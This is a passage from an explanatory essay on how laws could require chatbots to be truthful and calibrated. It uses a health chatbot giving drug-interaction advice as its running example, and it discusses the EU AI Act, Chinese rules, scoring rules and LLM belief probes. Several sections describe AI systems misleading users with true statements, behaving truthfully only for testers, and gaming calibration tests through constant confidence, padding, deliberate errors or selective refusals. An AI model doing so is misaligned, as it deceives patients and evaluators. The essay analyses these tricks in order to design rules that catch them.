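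Alternatively, the evaluators and a group of benchmark AI systems could each score the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. The statement would be negligent if both scores fell below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the evaluators, who have all the evidence, give a chatbot's statement that "these two drugs are safe together" a score of 0.05. If the benchmark systems give it 0.2, the statement is negligent, because they detected the danger and the chatbot should have done so too. If they give it 0.8, the statement is still false but not negligent, because AI systems at the time could not detect the error.

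Why the system made the statement doesn't matter, so evaluators don't have to find out whether a chatbot called the drugs safe because a seller paid for that answer or because its training was flawed. Corrêa and Mönig, by contrast, count an output as an AI falsehood only if the model had access to the truth. They treat other errors as "model incompetence", which falls under requirements for safety and reliability. If a developer trained a model entirely on flat-earth literature and it said the Earth was flat, they would call that incompetence. Evans and colleagues would probably call it negligent, because other systems get this right and the developer should have supplied better texts. Evans and colleagues' standard gives developers less reason to keep accurate information out of a model's training.

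The standard would also become stricter over time. As the benchmark systems improved, they would detect more falsehoods, so more statements would count as negligent. Evaluators could also raise the threshold. Evans and colleagues would start leniently and concentrate on severe falsehoods, which any well-informed person would see are far from the truth. They would make penalties rise steeply with severity.

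For the health chatbot, the result depends on the circumstances in which it gave its answer:

| What happened | Is the answer a negligent falsehood? |
|---|---|
| Standard references list the interaction, and comparable chatbots warn about it. | Yes. |
| Researchers discover the interaction a year after the answer. | No, because no system could have recognised the danger. |
| A safety agency published a warning last month, but the pharmacy chain never gave the chatbot access to such warnings. | Probably yes, and the chain would be responsible if it should have provided access. |
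| The chatbot says that it found no record of an interaction but cannot rule one out, and advises asking a pharmacist. | Probably not, unless it had easy access to a clear warning. |

A company can avoid the first and third errors with better testing and up-to-date sources. An outsider can check all four cases if similar systems are available for comparison.

### Testing before and after release

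Evans and colleagues propose two kinds of evaluation. Before release, a certification body would test whether a system is truthful enough. Afterwards, an adjudication body would examine statements that people report.

Certification requires a lot of testing. If a system states a negligent falsehood in response to one input in a thousand, evaluators need thousands of inputs just to estimate the rate, so they would have to automate much of the work. The test questions must also resemble those of real users. A chatbot might do well on neatly worded questions from pharmacists and badly on a worried parent's misspelled message. It could even be truthful with an automated tester but not with people. Adjudication avoids this mismatch because it deals with real conversations. Evans and colleagues also suggest checking the first few hundred conversations after release for falsehoods, if the users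 agree.

A simple average of accuracy scores can hide the worst errors. Ten statements that each score 0.9 fall short of full accuracy by a total of 1, the same as one blatant falsehood that scores 0. Evans and colleagues suggest raising each shortfall to a power. With a power of three, the ten minor inaccuracies add up to 0.01, while the blatant falsehood still counts as 1.

Requiring a system to avoid negligent falsehoods on every input is probably not feasible, since current methods produce models that behave erratically on some inputs. Evans and colleagues think a narrower guarantee may be achievable, for example that a system never defends an earlier mistake with another falsehood. Evaluators could test this with automated follow-up questions. If a chatbot called two drugs safe, they might show it contrary evidence and see whether it changed its answer.

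All of this requires evaluators who understand a subject at least as well as the system does. In 2021 Evans and colleagues could assume that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question. That assumption is much less safe today, so evaluators will increasingly need help from other AI systems whose truthfulness they have already established.

### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues worry more about small falsehoods than blatant ones. They use the term "careless speech" for output that sounds plausible, helpful and confident but contains factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. The idea draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's description of speakers who don't care whether what they say is true as long as it has the effect they want.

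A health chatbot might say that two drugs are safe together, leave out that this holds only at low doses, and cite a study that never examined the combination. A hurried doctor could easily miss the problem. One such answer may do no damage, but Wachter and colleagues fear millions of them will gradually degrade science, education and the shared knowledge of a democracy.

European law does not deal well with this kind of harm. Wachter and colleagues reviewed EU rules on speech that threatens people's health, reputation, privacy, equal treatment or public safety, and found that subtly inaccurate output fits none of these categories neatly. They also found few existing duties to tell the truth. These are mostly vague and limited to particular professions, sectors or state institutions, and they rarely apply to private companies. In their view, the AI Act and EU rules on product liability and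 online platforms did not fill the gap either.

Wachter and colleagues would therefore create a new duty for providers of both general-purpose and specialised language models to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to use open and democratic processes to align their models with "ground truth", the body of reliable information against which developers judge an answer. The proposal lists methods that can make models more reliable, including careful selection and annotation of training data, long-term feedback from experts, sound benchmarks, audits and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

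An outsider could check whether a provider had used these methods, but checking whether they had worked would be much harder because, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, the long-term harms are difficult to measure. The negligent-falsehood standard makes it easier to judge a particular statement, but in its early, lenient form it would miss many of the small errors that concern Wachter and colleagues. A regulator could combine the two approaches by penalising severe falsehoods individually and requiring providers to monitor and reduce the smaller ones. Having a public process define ground truth also brings back the danger of an official arbiter of truth.

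### What legislators have written

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy for their purpose. Providers must declare that level, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The article does not forbid false statements, so if a provider declares that its system answers 95% of questions about drug interactions correctly, and it does, a single wrong answer is not a breach. The provider would be in breach only if the declared figure were wrong or 95% were too low for the purpose.

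The word "appropriate" prevents a provider from meeting its duty just by declaring an accuracy of 60%. However, the article sets no figure, and for a chatbot even the choice of metric is debatable. An answer with nine trivially true sentences and one dangerous falsehood is 90% accurate if evaluators count sentences, but wrong if they count whole answers. Evans and colleagues warn that a metric based on the share of false claims would encourage systems to pad their answers with obvious truths.

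The article also covers only some chatbots. One that a company sells for medical use may qualify as high-risk, but a general assistant that people ask about their medicines probably does not. Companies that violate the high-risk duties can be fined. Corrêa and Mönig put the maximum fine for most violations of the act at €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

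Chinese regulators came close to banning falsehoods in their April 2023 draft rules for generative AI, which required generated content to be true and accurate. The final rules, issued that July, instead require providers to take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable.

Read literally, the draft would have made every hallucination a violation. A provider could have complied only by restricting its system to a narrow set of questions or by having it decline to answer a huge number of them. The final wording replaces the guarantee of accurate results with a duty about conduct, which a provider can fulfil even if some answers are wrong. The US Department of Energy's contract clause similarly requires reasonably designed processes. But conduct alone may not be enough under the Chinese wording, since a safeguard that leaves the error rate unchanged is hardly "effective".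 A provider would need to measure how often its system errs with and without its safeguards to show that they work.

### True statements that mislead

A chatbot can comply with a rule against false statements and still mislead people. Suppose a drug company pays for favourable answers, and a patient asks whether it is safe to combine the company's drug with another. The chatbot replies, "Thousands of patients take these two together." This is true, but the chatbot doesn't mention that doctors monitor those patients' hearts.

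Critics of truthfulness standards add that such a rule might not reduce deception much. If training rewards a system for making sales, and a regulator blocks nine of the ten methods it uses to mislead customers, the system may use the tenth more often. Customers could end up worse off if they see that the chatbot is certified as truthful and stop checking what it tells them, because they would be more vulnerable to whatever the certificate doesn't cover.

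Even admissions of uncertainty can mislead. If an otherwise knowledgeable chatbot says it has "no idea" whether a drug is dangerous, a patient may conclude that there is no serious evidence against it. This complicates the proposal by Evans and colleagues, under which cautious statements and silence are nearly always safe.

Evans and colleagues accept that people want more from an honest adviser than avoiding falsehoods. Their wider ideal, "broad truthfulness", also includes not misleading people with true statements and being open about the limits of one's knowledge. They consider it too vague for a standard, because developers would not know what it required and evaluators could not judge violations fairly. They defend the narrower rule of avoiding falsehoods as a first step that would prevent much of the harm.

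They also propose truthfulness amplification, in which users question the system about its own answers. The patient could ask, "Would an independent pharmacist think you had left out something important?" If the chatbot answers yes, the patient learns of the problem. If it answers no, it has made an explicit claim that evaluators can judge, and the misleading omission has led to a negligent falsehood. If it refuses to answer, the patient has a reason to distrust it. Evans and colleagues imagine specialised auditors with a public record of past judgements, so that it would be fairly clear what they would conclude.

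Follow-up questions can reveal honest mistakes as well. If a chatbot had a one-in-ten chance of error on each of three questions, and the errors were independent, it would get all three wrong one time in a thousand. In practice errors often share a cause, such as an outdated database, and then three consistent answers are little better evidence of accuracy than one.

The main weakness of amplification is that somebody has to ask the questions. A patient who already trusts the chatbot probably won't, and a system that knows its users well might mislead only those who never ask. Certification bodies can help protect these users by running the questions automatically over thousands of test conversations, but they would still miss deception that depends on personal details no test user shares.

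The strength of the objection depends largely on what the provider gains from misleading people. If the provider has no commercial interest in the answer, most of the chatbot's errors will be accidental, and a rule against negligent falsehoods should remove many of them without pushing the system towards subtler ways of misleading people. A chatbot that earns its provider a commission is more worrying, and a regulator would have good reason to restrict the commission as well as the false statements. In both cases, a certificate should describe only what evaluators tested, such as "rarely states clear falsehoods about medicines", because a broader label like "truthful AI" would give patients more reason to stop checking the answers.

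## Can a rule require an AI system to be calibrated?

A certificate that a chatbot rarely states clear falsehoods about medicines doesn't cover how sure the chatbot sounds. A patient who reads that it is "90% sure" two drugs are safe together will probably take both, while one who reads "60% sure" may call a pharmacist first. Evans and colleagues count good calibration as part of broad truthfulness, which they consider too vague for a standard. But calibration alone has an exact definition, and evaluators can measure it without looking inside the system. However, a system can satisfy that definition and still not help users decide which answers to trust.

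### A property of many answers

Take a population of questions, together with the system's answers to them. The system is calibrated on that population if the following holds for every confidence p that it states:

> P(the answer is correct, given that the stated confidence is p) = p

A single answer given with 90% confidence cannot show whether a system is calibrated, because calibration depends on the share of such answers that are right. The exception is a wrong answer given with 100% confidence, which rules out perfect calibration, though a provider could avoid this by capping stated confidence at 99%.

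Calibration is defined over a particular set of questions. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a system can be calibrated on a whole set and badly calibrated on parts of it. Suppose a health chatbot gives 1,000 answers, each with 80% confidence. It gets 765 of 900 questions about adults right (85%), but only 35 of 100 questions about children. It is right 800 times overall, so it is perfectly calibrated on the full set, but parents who rely on the 80% figure get a wrong answer almost two times in three.

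A rule that only required a system to be calibrated would leave open which questions count, and a provider would naturally pick a set on which its system does well. A rule also can't require calibration on every possible subset, because one subset is the answers that turned out wrong, and any confidence above zero is too high for those. The rule has to specify groups of questions that people can recognise before they know the answer, such as questions about children or about drugs approved in the past year.

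### Why perfect calibration can be worthless

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Evaluators group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

Two hypothetical systems answer the same 300 questions, and each gets 210 right. System A gives 90% confidence for 200 answers, of which 150 are right, and 60% confidence for the other 100, of which 60 are right. Its 60% confidence is accurate, but only 75% of its 90%-confidence answers are right. That gap of 0.15 on two-thirds of the answers gives it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10. System B gives 70% confidence for all 300 answers. Since 210 is 70% of 300, its ECE is 0.

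B is perfect by this measure, although its confidence is no guide to which of its answers are correct. A is overconfident, but its "90%" answers are right more often than its "60%" answers.

The Brier score, a broader measure, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better.

> A: (150 × 0.1² + 50 × 0.9² + 60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) ÷ 300 = 0.22
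>
> B: (210 × 0.3² + 90 × 0.7²) ÷ 300 = 0.21

B still scores better. But without any new medical knowledge, A's provider can use the record to have the system output "75%" wherever it used to output "90%". A's ECE then falls to 0 and its Brier score to 0.205, which is better than B's.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain the difference by treating a forecaster's work as two tasks. The forecaster sorts cases into bins and puts a label, such as 90%, on each bin. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score, which measures how wrong the labels are, and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are within each bin. Statisticians often split the second part again:

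> Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

The calibration error in this formula is the average squared gap. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right, and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both systems. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin is from the overall accuracy. For A it is 2/3 × (0.75 − 0.70)² + 1/3 × (0.60 − 0.70)² = 0.005.

| System | ECE | Calibration error (squared) | Resolution | Brier score |
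|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.22 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| A with corrected figures | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.205 |

Anyone with the record can correct A's labels afterwards, but B's answers contain no distinction to recover. Yet a rule that set only a maximum ECE of, say, 0.05 would pass B and fail A. A provider could comply by making its system state its average accuracy every time. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, warns of the same problem and reports the Brier score and AUROC alongside ECE. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for B, the same as chance, and about 0.58 for A, with or without the correction.

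Vague confidence can also serve the provider's interests. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies a sender who must pass a calibration test but wants to influence the receiver of the forecasts. Truthful forecasts pass the test, but so do coarser ones that average the true probabilities. Suppose half of a shop's supplements are 90% likely to be safe with a customer's medicine, the other half are 50% likely, and customers buy only if the stated likelihood is at least 70%. If the shop's chatbot gives a figure of 70% for every supplement, it is calibrated, and customers will buy the riskier half as well.

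### Scoring rules that reward accurate confidence

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a system can expect its best score only by stating the probability it actually has. The Brier score has this property. If the chance that an answer is right is q and the system states p, then:

> expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The system cannot change the last term, so it does best by setting p equal to q. A chatbot with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.24 if it says "60%" and 0.33 if it says "90%".

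ECE lacks this property, and on a finite sample it can give an accurate forecaster a worse score than a less accurate one. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the true probabilities lie between one-third and two-thirds. A forecaster who states each one exactly never uses the same figure twice, so every bin contains a single case. The observed frequency in each bin is either 0 or 1, which differs from the forecast by at least one-third, so the ECE is also at least one-third. A forecaster who always says 50% has an ECE close to zero. Hartline, Hu and Wu also prove that on all previously known calibration measures, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never makes the score worse, whatever the outcomes.

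Their alternative splits the forecasts into two bins at a randomly chosen boundary, squares the total error in each bin, and averages the result over all possible boundaries. On this measure, stating the true probabilities always gives the best expected score. It works when evaluators score a batch of forecasts together, such as answers to a set of test questions. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that when outcomes arrive one at a time and the forecaster can react to them, no measure can be exactly truthful and still reliably distinguish calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, had already constructed a measure that comes within a constant factor of being truthful.

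The Brier score has weaknesses of its own as a legal standard. A calibrated system gets a perfect score of zero only if it is always certain and right, so no single pass mark suits every set of questions. Differences in accuracy also distort comparisons between systems, as *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) explains for calibration measures generally. Suppose two chatbots differ only in accuracy, and both state 90% confidence on average when they are right and 70% when they are wrong. If one is right 85% of the time, its average confidence is 87%, which is 2 points too high. If the other is right half the time, its average confidence is 80%, which is 30 points too high.

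Scoring a chatbot's confidence in its own answers creates a more serious loophole. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the weather, a chatbot can affect the outcome it predicts by choosing its answer. If it picks at random among four options and says "25%", it can expect a Brier score of 0.1875, better than the corrected System A. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and says "0%", it scores a perfect 0. Evaluators can prevent this by asking for the probability of something the system does not control, such as whether two named drugs interact, or by also requiring a minimum accuracy. Asking for a probability on every option of a multiple-choice question also helps, if the score uses all of them. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a measure that is truthful for yes-or-no outcomes is no longer truthful if evaluators apply it only to the confidence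 a system reports in its chosen option.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

System B needed to know its own average accuracy, but economists and statisticians have proved that a forecaster can pass many tests without knowing even that.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, imagined a forecaster who states the probability of rain day after day while an opponent, Nature, chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a deterministic rule, Nature can make his forecasts miscalibrated, for example by sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and sunshine otherwise. If he may randomise, he can get his stated probabilities as close as he likes to the observed frequencies, whatever weather Nature chooses.

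*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of this research, outlines a proof that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing any meteorology. Suppose he knew the probabilities with which his opponent, Nature, would choose each sequence of wet and dry days. He could then work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest permitted figure, and be calibrated up to the rounding. The minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, then implies that he has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against every sequence. The strategy requires a long run of days, the result of each day before the next forecast, and an opponent who cannot see his next random draw in advance.

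Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the problem extends beyond calibration. If a test reaches a verdict in finite time and is unlikely to reject a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever process generates the data, then an ignorant forecaster can pass it with the same high probability on every possible sequence. Foster and Vohra give an intuition for this. If some process generated data that defeated every ignorant forecaster, a forecaster could state that process's probabilities and would be likely to pass. Keeping the test secret does not help, because a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones.

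Some manipulations are simple. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) describes a test that a forecaster passes if he gave the actual sequence of events a higher probability than a benchmark did. A forecaster who knows nothing can copy the benchmark, pick one sequence at random, lower its probability to zero, and spread the probability he removed over all the others. He then passes unless that sequence occurs. With 20 days of rain or sunshine, there are more than a million possible sequences, so his chance of failing is less than one in a million.

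A regulator can rule out Foster and Vohra's strategy by having the system answer a fixed set of questions before anyone reveals the results, because the system then cannot adjust its later forecasts to its earlier record. But the provider can use simpler methods. It can test the system on similar questions, find that it gets 70% of them right, and have it report 70% confidence for every answer. If the questions are public, the provider can train the system on them until it knows every answer and truthfully reports near-certainty, which would give it a perfect score on the test without improving its judgement on anything else.

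Monitoring after release is closer to the theorems' conditions, because the provider learns which answers were wrong and can change what the system says next. Foster and Hart consider replacing each forecast with the frequency observed on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same figure. They prove that this lowers the Brier score in the long run by as much as the calibration error. If only 40% of the "70%" answers so far were right, the next one becomes "40%". The answers are still sorted into the same groups, so the sorting is as informative as before. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several other ways to recalibrate a finished model. A calibration rule is therefore unusually easy to comply with, which is an advantage if the system's confidence is informative and a problem if it isn't.

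The theorems also suggest how to design a better test. Sandroni's result assumes that the test must pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever process produces the outcomes, even one in which nobody could say more than "70%" about each case. A regulator who asks about drug interactions knows that the questions have settled answers, and can fail a system that cannot tell true answers from false ones. Pomatto shows more generally that a test can screen out ignorant forecasters if the tester starts with a suitably restricted set of possible processes. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, identify tests that ignorant forecasters cannot pass, but these tests depend on what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. A tester could ask a chatbot for those predictions much more easily than a human expert, though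 Foster and Vohra note that some such tests may take extremely long to expose an ignorant forecaster.

Comparing forecasters is more practical. According to Foster and Vohra, proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot validate one forecaster against an unknown process. A regulator could therefore require a system to beat a simple rival, such as a forecaster who always states the average. A provider can correct its system's labels with almost no effort, but the system can meet a minimum resolution only if it has some information about the subject.

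### Confidence in ordinary conversation

Instead of percentages, most chatbots use phrases like "probably" or "it's likely that" or, most often, give no indication of confidence. Readers may take "probably safe" to mean 55% or 95%, so an evaluator who wants to compute a Brier score must first assign the word a number. A regulator could publish a scale that treats "probably" as 70%, for example, but patients who have never seen the scale would still read the word in their own way.

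Evaluators can test hedging words without converting them into numbers. They could collect all claims marked "almost certainly", "probably" and "possibly" and check whether the first group is right most often and the last group least often. This shows whether the hedges carry information, but not whether they are too strong. Some hedges are also just polite. "You may want to check with your pharmacist" might appear under every answer, like the permanent disclaimers that courts have had to consider.

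Asking a chatbot to state its confidence as a number avoids the ambiguity, but the number may not match how the chatbot normally talks. A system could tell an evaluator it is 60% sure that two drugs are safe, yet tell a patient flatly that they are. A rule about elicited confidence therefore benefits users only if the product shows them the number or its ordinary wording matches it.

It also matters when a model is asked for its confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that models stated before solving a problem with the confidence they stated afterwards. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence was no better than chance beforehand (AUROC 0.500) but quite informative afterwards (0.791). The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on the timing of the question, which a statute would be unlikely to mention.

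Long answers make it unclear what the stated confidence refers to. If an answer contains ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. "95% sure" would then be accurate for each claim but far too high for the whole answer. An evaluator can split answers into claims and score each one, but a system can then improve its score by adding trivial claims. If System A adds 900 trivial, true claims to its 300 answers and states them all with complete certainty, its ECE drops from 0.10 to 0.025, although its confidence about drugs is as inflated as before. To prevent this, evaluators would need to choose the claims that matter before looking at the confidence.

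Refusals raise a similar issue. If evaluators exclude refusals, a system can improve its measured calibration by declining the questions on which it would be overconfident. If evaluators count every refusal as ignorance, they penalise systems that decline for other reasons, such as copyright.

### How well current models state their confidence

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, from science trivia to law school logic puzzles. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles, which they got right 58.6% of the time, but all except the smallest model were underconfident on easy science questions and reading comprehension. People show the same pattern, known as the "hard-easy effect". A plausible explanation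 is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so it stays too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

To separate difficulty from subject matter, Michael and colleagues also asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the correct probability. For the one-year range, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. Across all the ranges, models marketed for reasoning had an average ECE of 0.037 and ordinary chat models 0.150, although the two groups guessed about equally well. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025. The hard-easy effect matters more for a regulator than the ranking of models, because whoever chooses the test questions can make the same system look overconfident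 or underconfident.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, most of them more recent, on 200 multiple-choice questions that they wrote themselves and kept private. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model chose an option and stated a probability, and the researchers repeated the test three times. They scored a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence.

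Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right and scored 0.105, though one person's result is weak evidence of how models compare with people. Providers have released newer models since, but the spread suggests that models can state their confidence well on such questions and that buyers cannot assume a given model will.

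The results were much worse when a model had to judge its chances on unsolved problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas saying "50%" every time would have scored 0.25.

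Its confidence was still informative. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, but only five of the other 70, and the AUROC was 0.714. So it resembles System A: its labels are badly wrong, but its sorting is useful. This evidence is limited because the model chose the problems itself and several of the nine solutions relied on shared arguments. A provider could correct the labels only with a record of earlier attempts on similar problems, and for research questions that record is short.

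Asking a question repeatedly can reveal failures that don't show up in a single answer. Matta and colleagues put 1,500 short factual questions to Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mid-sized open model, 16 times each. The model often gave several incompatible answers to the same question, each with nearly complete stated confidence. Its stated probabilities for different answers to one question added up to about 600% on average, instead of 100%. The share of attempts that agreed with each other predicted accuracy much better than the model's stated confidence did. A regulator can run this check through the ordinary product, but it requires many more queries.

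Even a well-calibrated system's confidence scores may not separate correct answers from wrong ones well enough to be useful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a calibrated system that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71, which is in line with published results. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the provider would have to discard 52% of the correct ones. This is a strong reason for a rule to set a minimum for how well the scores separate the two (resolution) as well as a maximum calibration error.

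### A specimen rule

An enforceable rule would have to settle all these choices in advance. A rule for a health chatbot might read as follows. The thresholds are illustrative, and a regulator would set the actual ones after a trial.

1. **Domain.** The test covers whether two prescription medicines have a serious interaction, according to a named reference work on the day of the test. The tester scores questions about adults and children separately.
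2. **Elicitation.** The tester uses the version that patients use and asks in patients' wording. After the chatbot answers, the tester requests the probability of a serious interaction, in steps of ten percentage points. If it refuses, the tester enters the overall share of pairs that interact.
3. **Scoring rule.** The tester computes the Brier score and splits it into its parts. The calibration error must not exceed 0.01 for either group.
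4. **Minimum resolution.** In each group, resolution must be at least 30% of the uncertainty.
5. **Fresh items.** For every round, the tester draws 1,000 new pairs per group at random, withholds them from the provider until the test, and does not use them again.

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 pairs for adults interact seriously. The uncertainty is 0.21, so the chatbot needs a resolution of at least 0.063. A chatbot that gives every pair a 30% probability is perfectly calibrated but fails because its resolution is zero. A second chatbot gives 250 pairs an 80% probability, and 200 of them interact. It gives the remaining 750 a 10% probability, and 100 of them interact. Its resolution is about 0.083 and its calibration error about 0.001, so it passes.

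The second chatbot also gave 100 dangerous combinations only a 10% chance of being dangerous. The Brier score penalizes a missed interaction and a false alarm equally, but a missed interaction is worse for the patient. A regulator should therefore add a separate limit on missed interactions, or keep the rule against negligent falsehoods alongside this one.

If the test asks about the drugs rather than the chatbot's own answer, the chatbot can't improve its score by making deliberate errors. Requiring figures in fixed steps avoids disputes about how to group them into bins. With 11 possible figures and 1,000 drug pairs, chance adds less than 0.002 on average to the calibration error of a perfectly calibrated system, so few good systems would fail by chance. The tester should also compare each figure with the answer before it. If a chatbot tells patients that two drugs are safe together, then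 tells the tester there is a 60% chance of a serious interaction, it hasn't told the patients how uncertain it is.

A provider can comply by recalibrating its system and giving it access to good references, and an outsider can check the result without the model's weights or any measure of its internal confidence. A provider that has already released a weak system might meet the calibration limit within days, but reaching the required resolution would take longer. The tester has to keep producing new questions, which is feasible for drug pairs because there are so many. By contrast, the US executive order demands that models acknowledge uncertainty but doesn't specify a set of questions, a way of eliciting confidence or a score, so a vendor and an agency could disagree indefinitely about whether a model had done so.

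The rule also depends on a reference work that both sides accept. For drug interactions, a regulator can probably name one, and it can exclude drug pairs on which the leading references disagree. On a disputed question such as the effect of minimum wages, a system could still state a probability, but nobody could score it without first settling the dispute.

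## Do language models have beliefs or confidence that can be measured?

A tester can apply the specimen rule without knowing what the health chatbot believes. But accusing the chatbot of lying about two drugs means claiming that it had registered the danger and answered otherwise. To prove that, an investigator needs an account of what counts as a belief in a language model and a way to detect one.

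### What would make an internal state a belief?

People attribute beliefs to each other without looking inside anyone's head, and interpretationist philosophers such as Donald Davidson build a theory of belief on this practice. Roughly, they hold that someone has a belief if attributing it makes the best sense of what they say and do. The interpreter has to apply a principle of charity and assume that the subject is mostly right about plain matters, such as whether it is raining, because otherwise no behaviour would count as evidence of any particular belief.

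Evans and colleagues set two criteria for ascribing beliefs to AI systems, drawing partly on this tradition. They cite Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as having beliefs and goals where this is useful. The first criterion, that the ascribed beliefs predict what the system does when it acts competently, can be checked from behaviour alone. Suppose the chatbot tells patients that the drugs are safe but lists the interaction whenever someone asks it to draft a package leaflet. A belief that the drugs are dangerous, combined with an instruction to please the seller, would predict both. Checking the second criterion, that the beliefs correspond to the computations behind the behaviour, requires examining the system's internals.

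Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider behaviour alone too thin a basis. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, or by paying them according to the Brier score of their forecasts. A language model cannot receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about it. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter a model's activations, the numbers that its network computes while processing a text, which they can hardly do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, some mark by which the network tags a sentence as true or false and which it then uses to work out its output. They set four requirements, each a matter of degree:

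- Accuracy: on settled questions where the model should know the answer, the representation mostly marks true sentences as true.
- Coherence: it gives the same result for different wordings of one claim, and its results for "A", "not A" and "A and B" fit together.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, for drugs as well as for cities.
- Use: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in determining what to output.

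Researchers usually try to measure a model's beliefs with a probe, a small classifier that takes some of the model's activations as input and estimates a property such as whether a sentence is true. High accuracy on one set of sentences is not enough to show that a probe detects truth. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false sentences well, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

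Coherence is easier to test because it does not require knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation cannot mark both "even" and "odd" as true. However, many properties other than truth are just as coherent. "Most Westerners believe this" and "this is true and easy to verify online" also give consistent results when a statement is reworded. A probe that tracked popular opinion would work well on capital cities but fail on the medical misconceptions that an inspector might want to investigate.

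Uniformity also matters to an inspector, because researchers can only train a probe on questions whose answers they know, and the inspector wants to use it on others. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the pattern of activations that marks truth could differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and observing how the model's output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising a customer who wants to save money and is choosing between a $50 record player and a $75 one. If an experimenter pushes the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, and the model then recommends the $75 player "because it is cheaper", the model was probably using that representation. Marks and Tegmark ran a simple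 version of this test with true-or-false questions. No comprehensive test exists, partly because the same belief leads to different outputs depending on what else drives the model. For example, a model trying to inform and a model trying to deceive both do better with accurate beliefs, but they would say different things.

### Two reasons to doubt that there is anything to find

Some researchers deny that language models could have beliefs. Murray Shanahan has argued that a basic language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. A text predictor might likewise represent which drugs interact because this helps it predict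 medical text. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that such representations exist, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that they may not.

Another sceptical view is that a language model only voices characters, even though its network contains plenty of information. It can write as a pharmacist, a salesman or a helpful assistant, and on this view, asking what it believes is like asking whether a novelist believes what the swindler in her book says. We can ask what each character believes within the story, but the model need not have any beliefs of its own.

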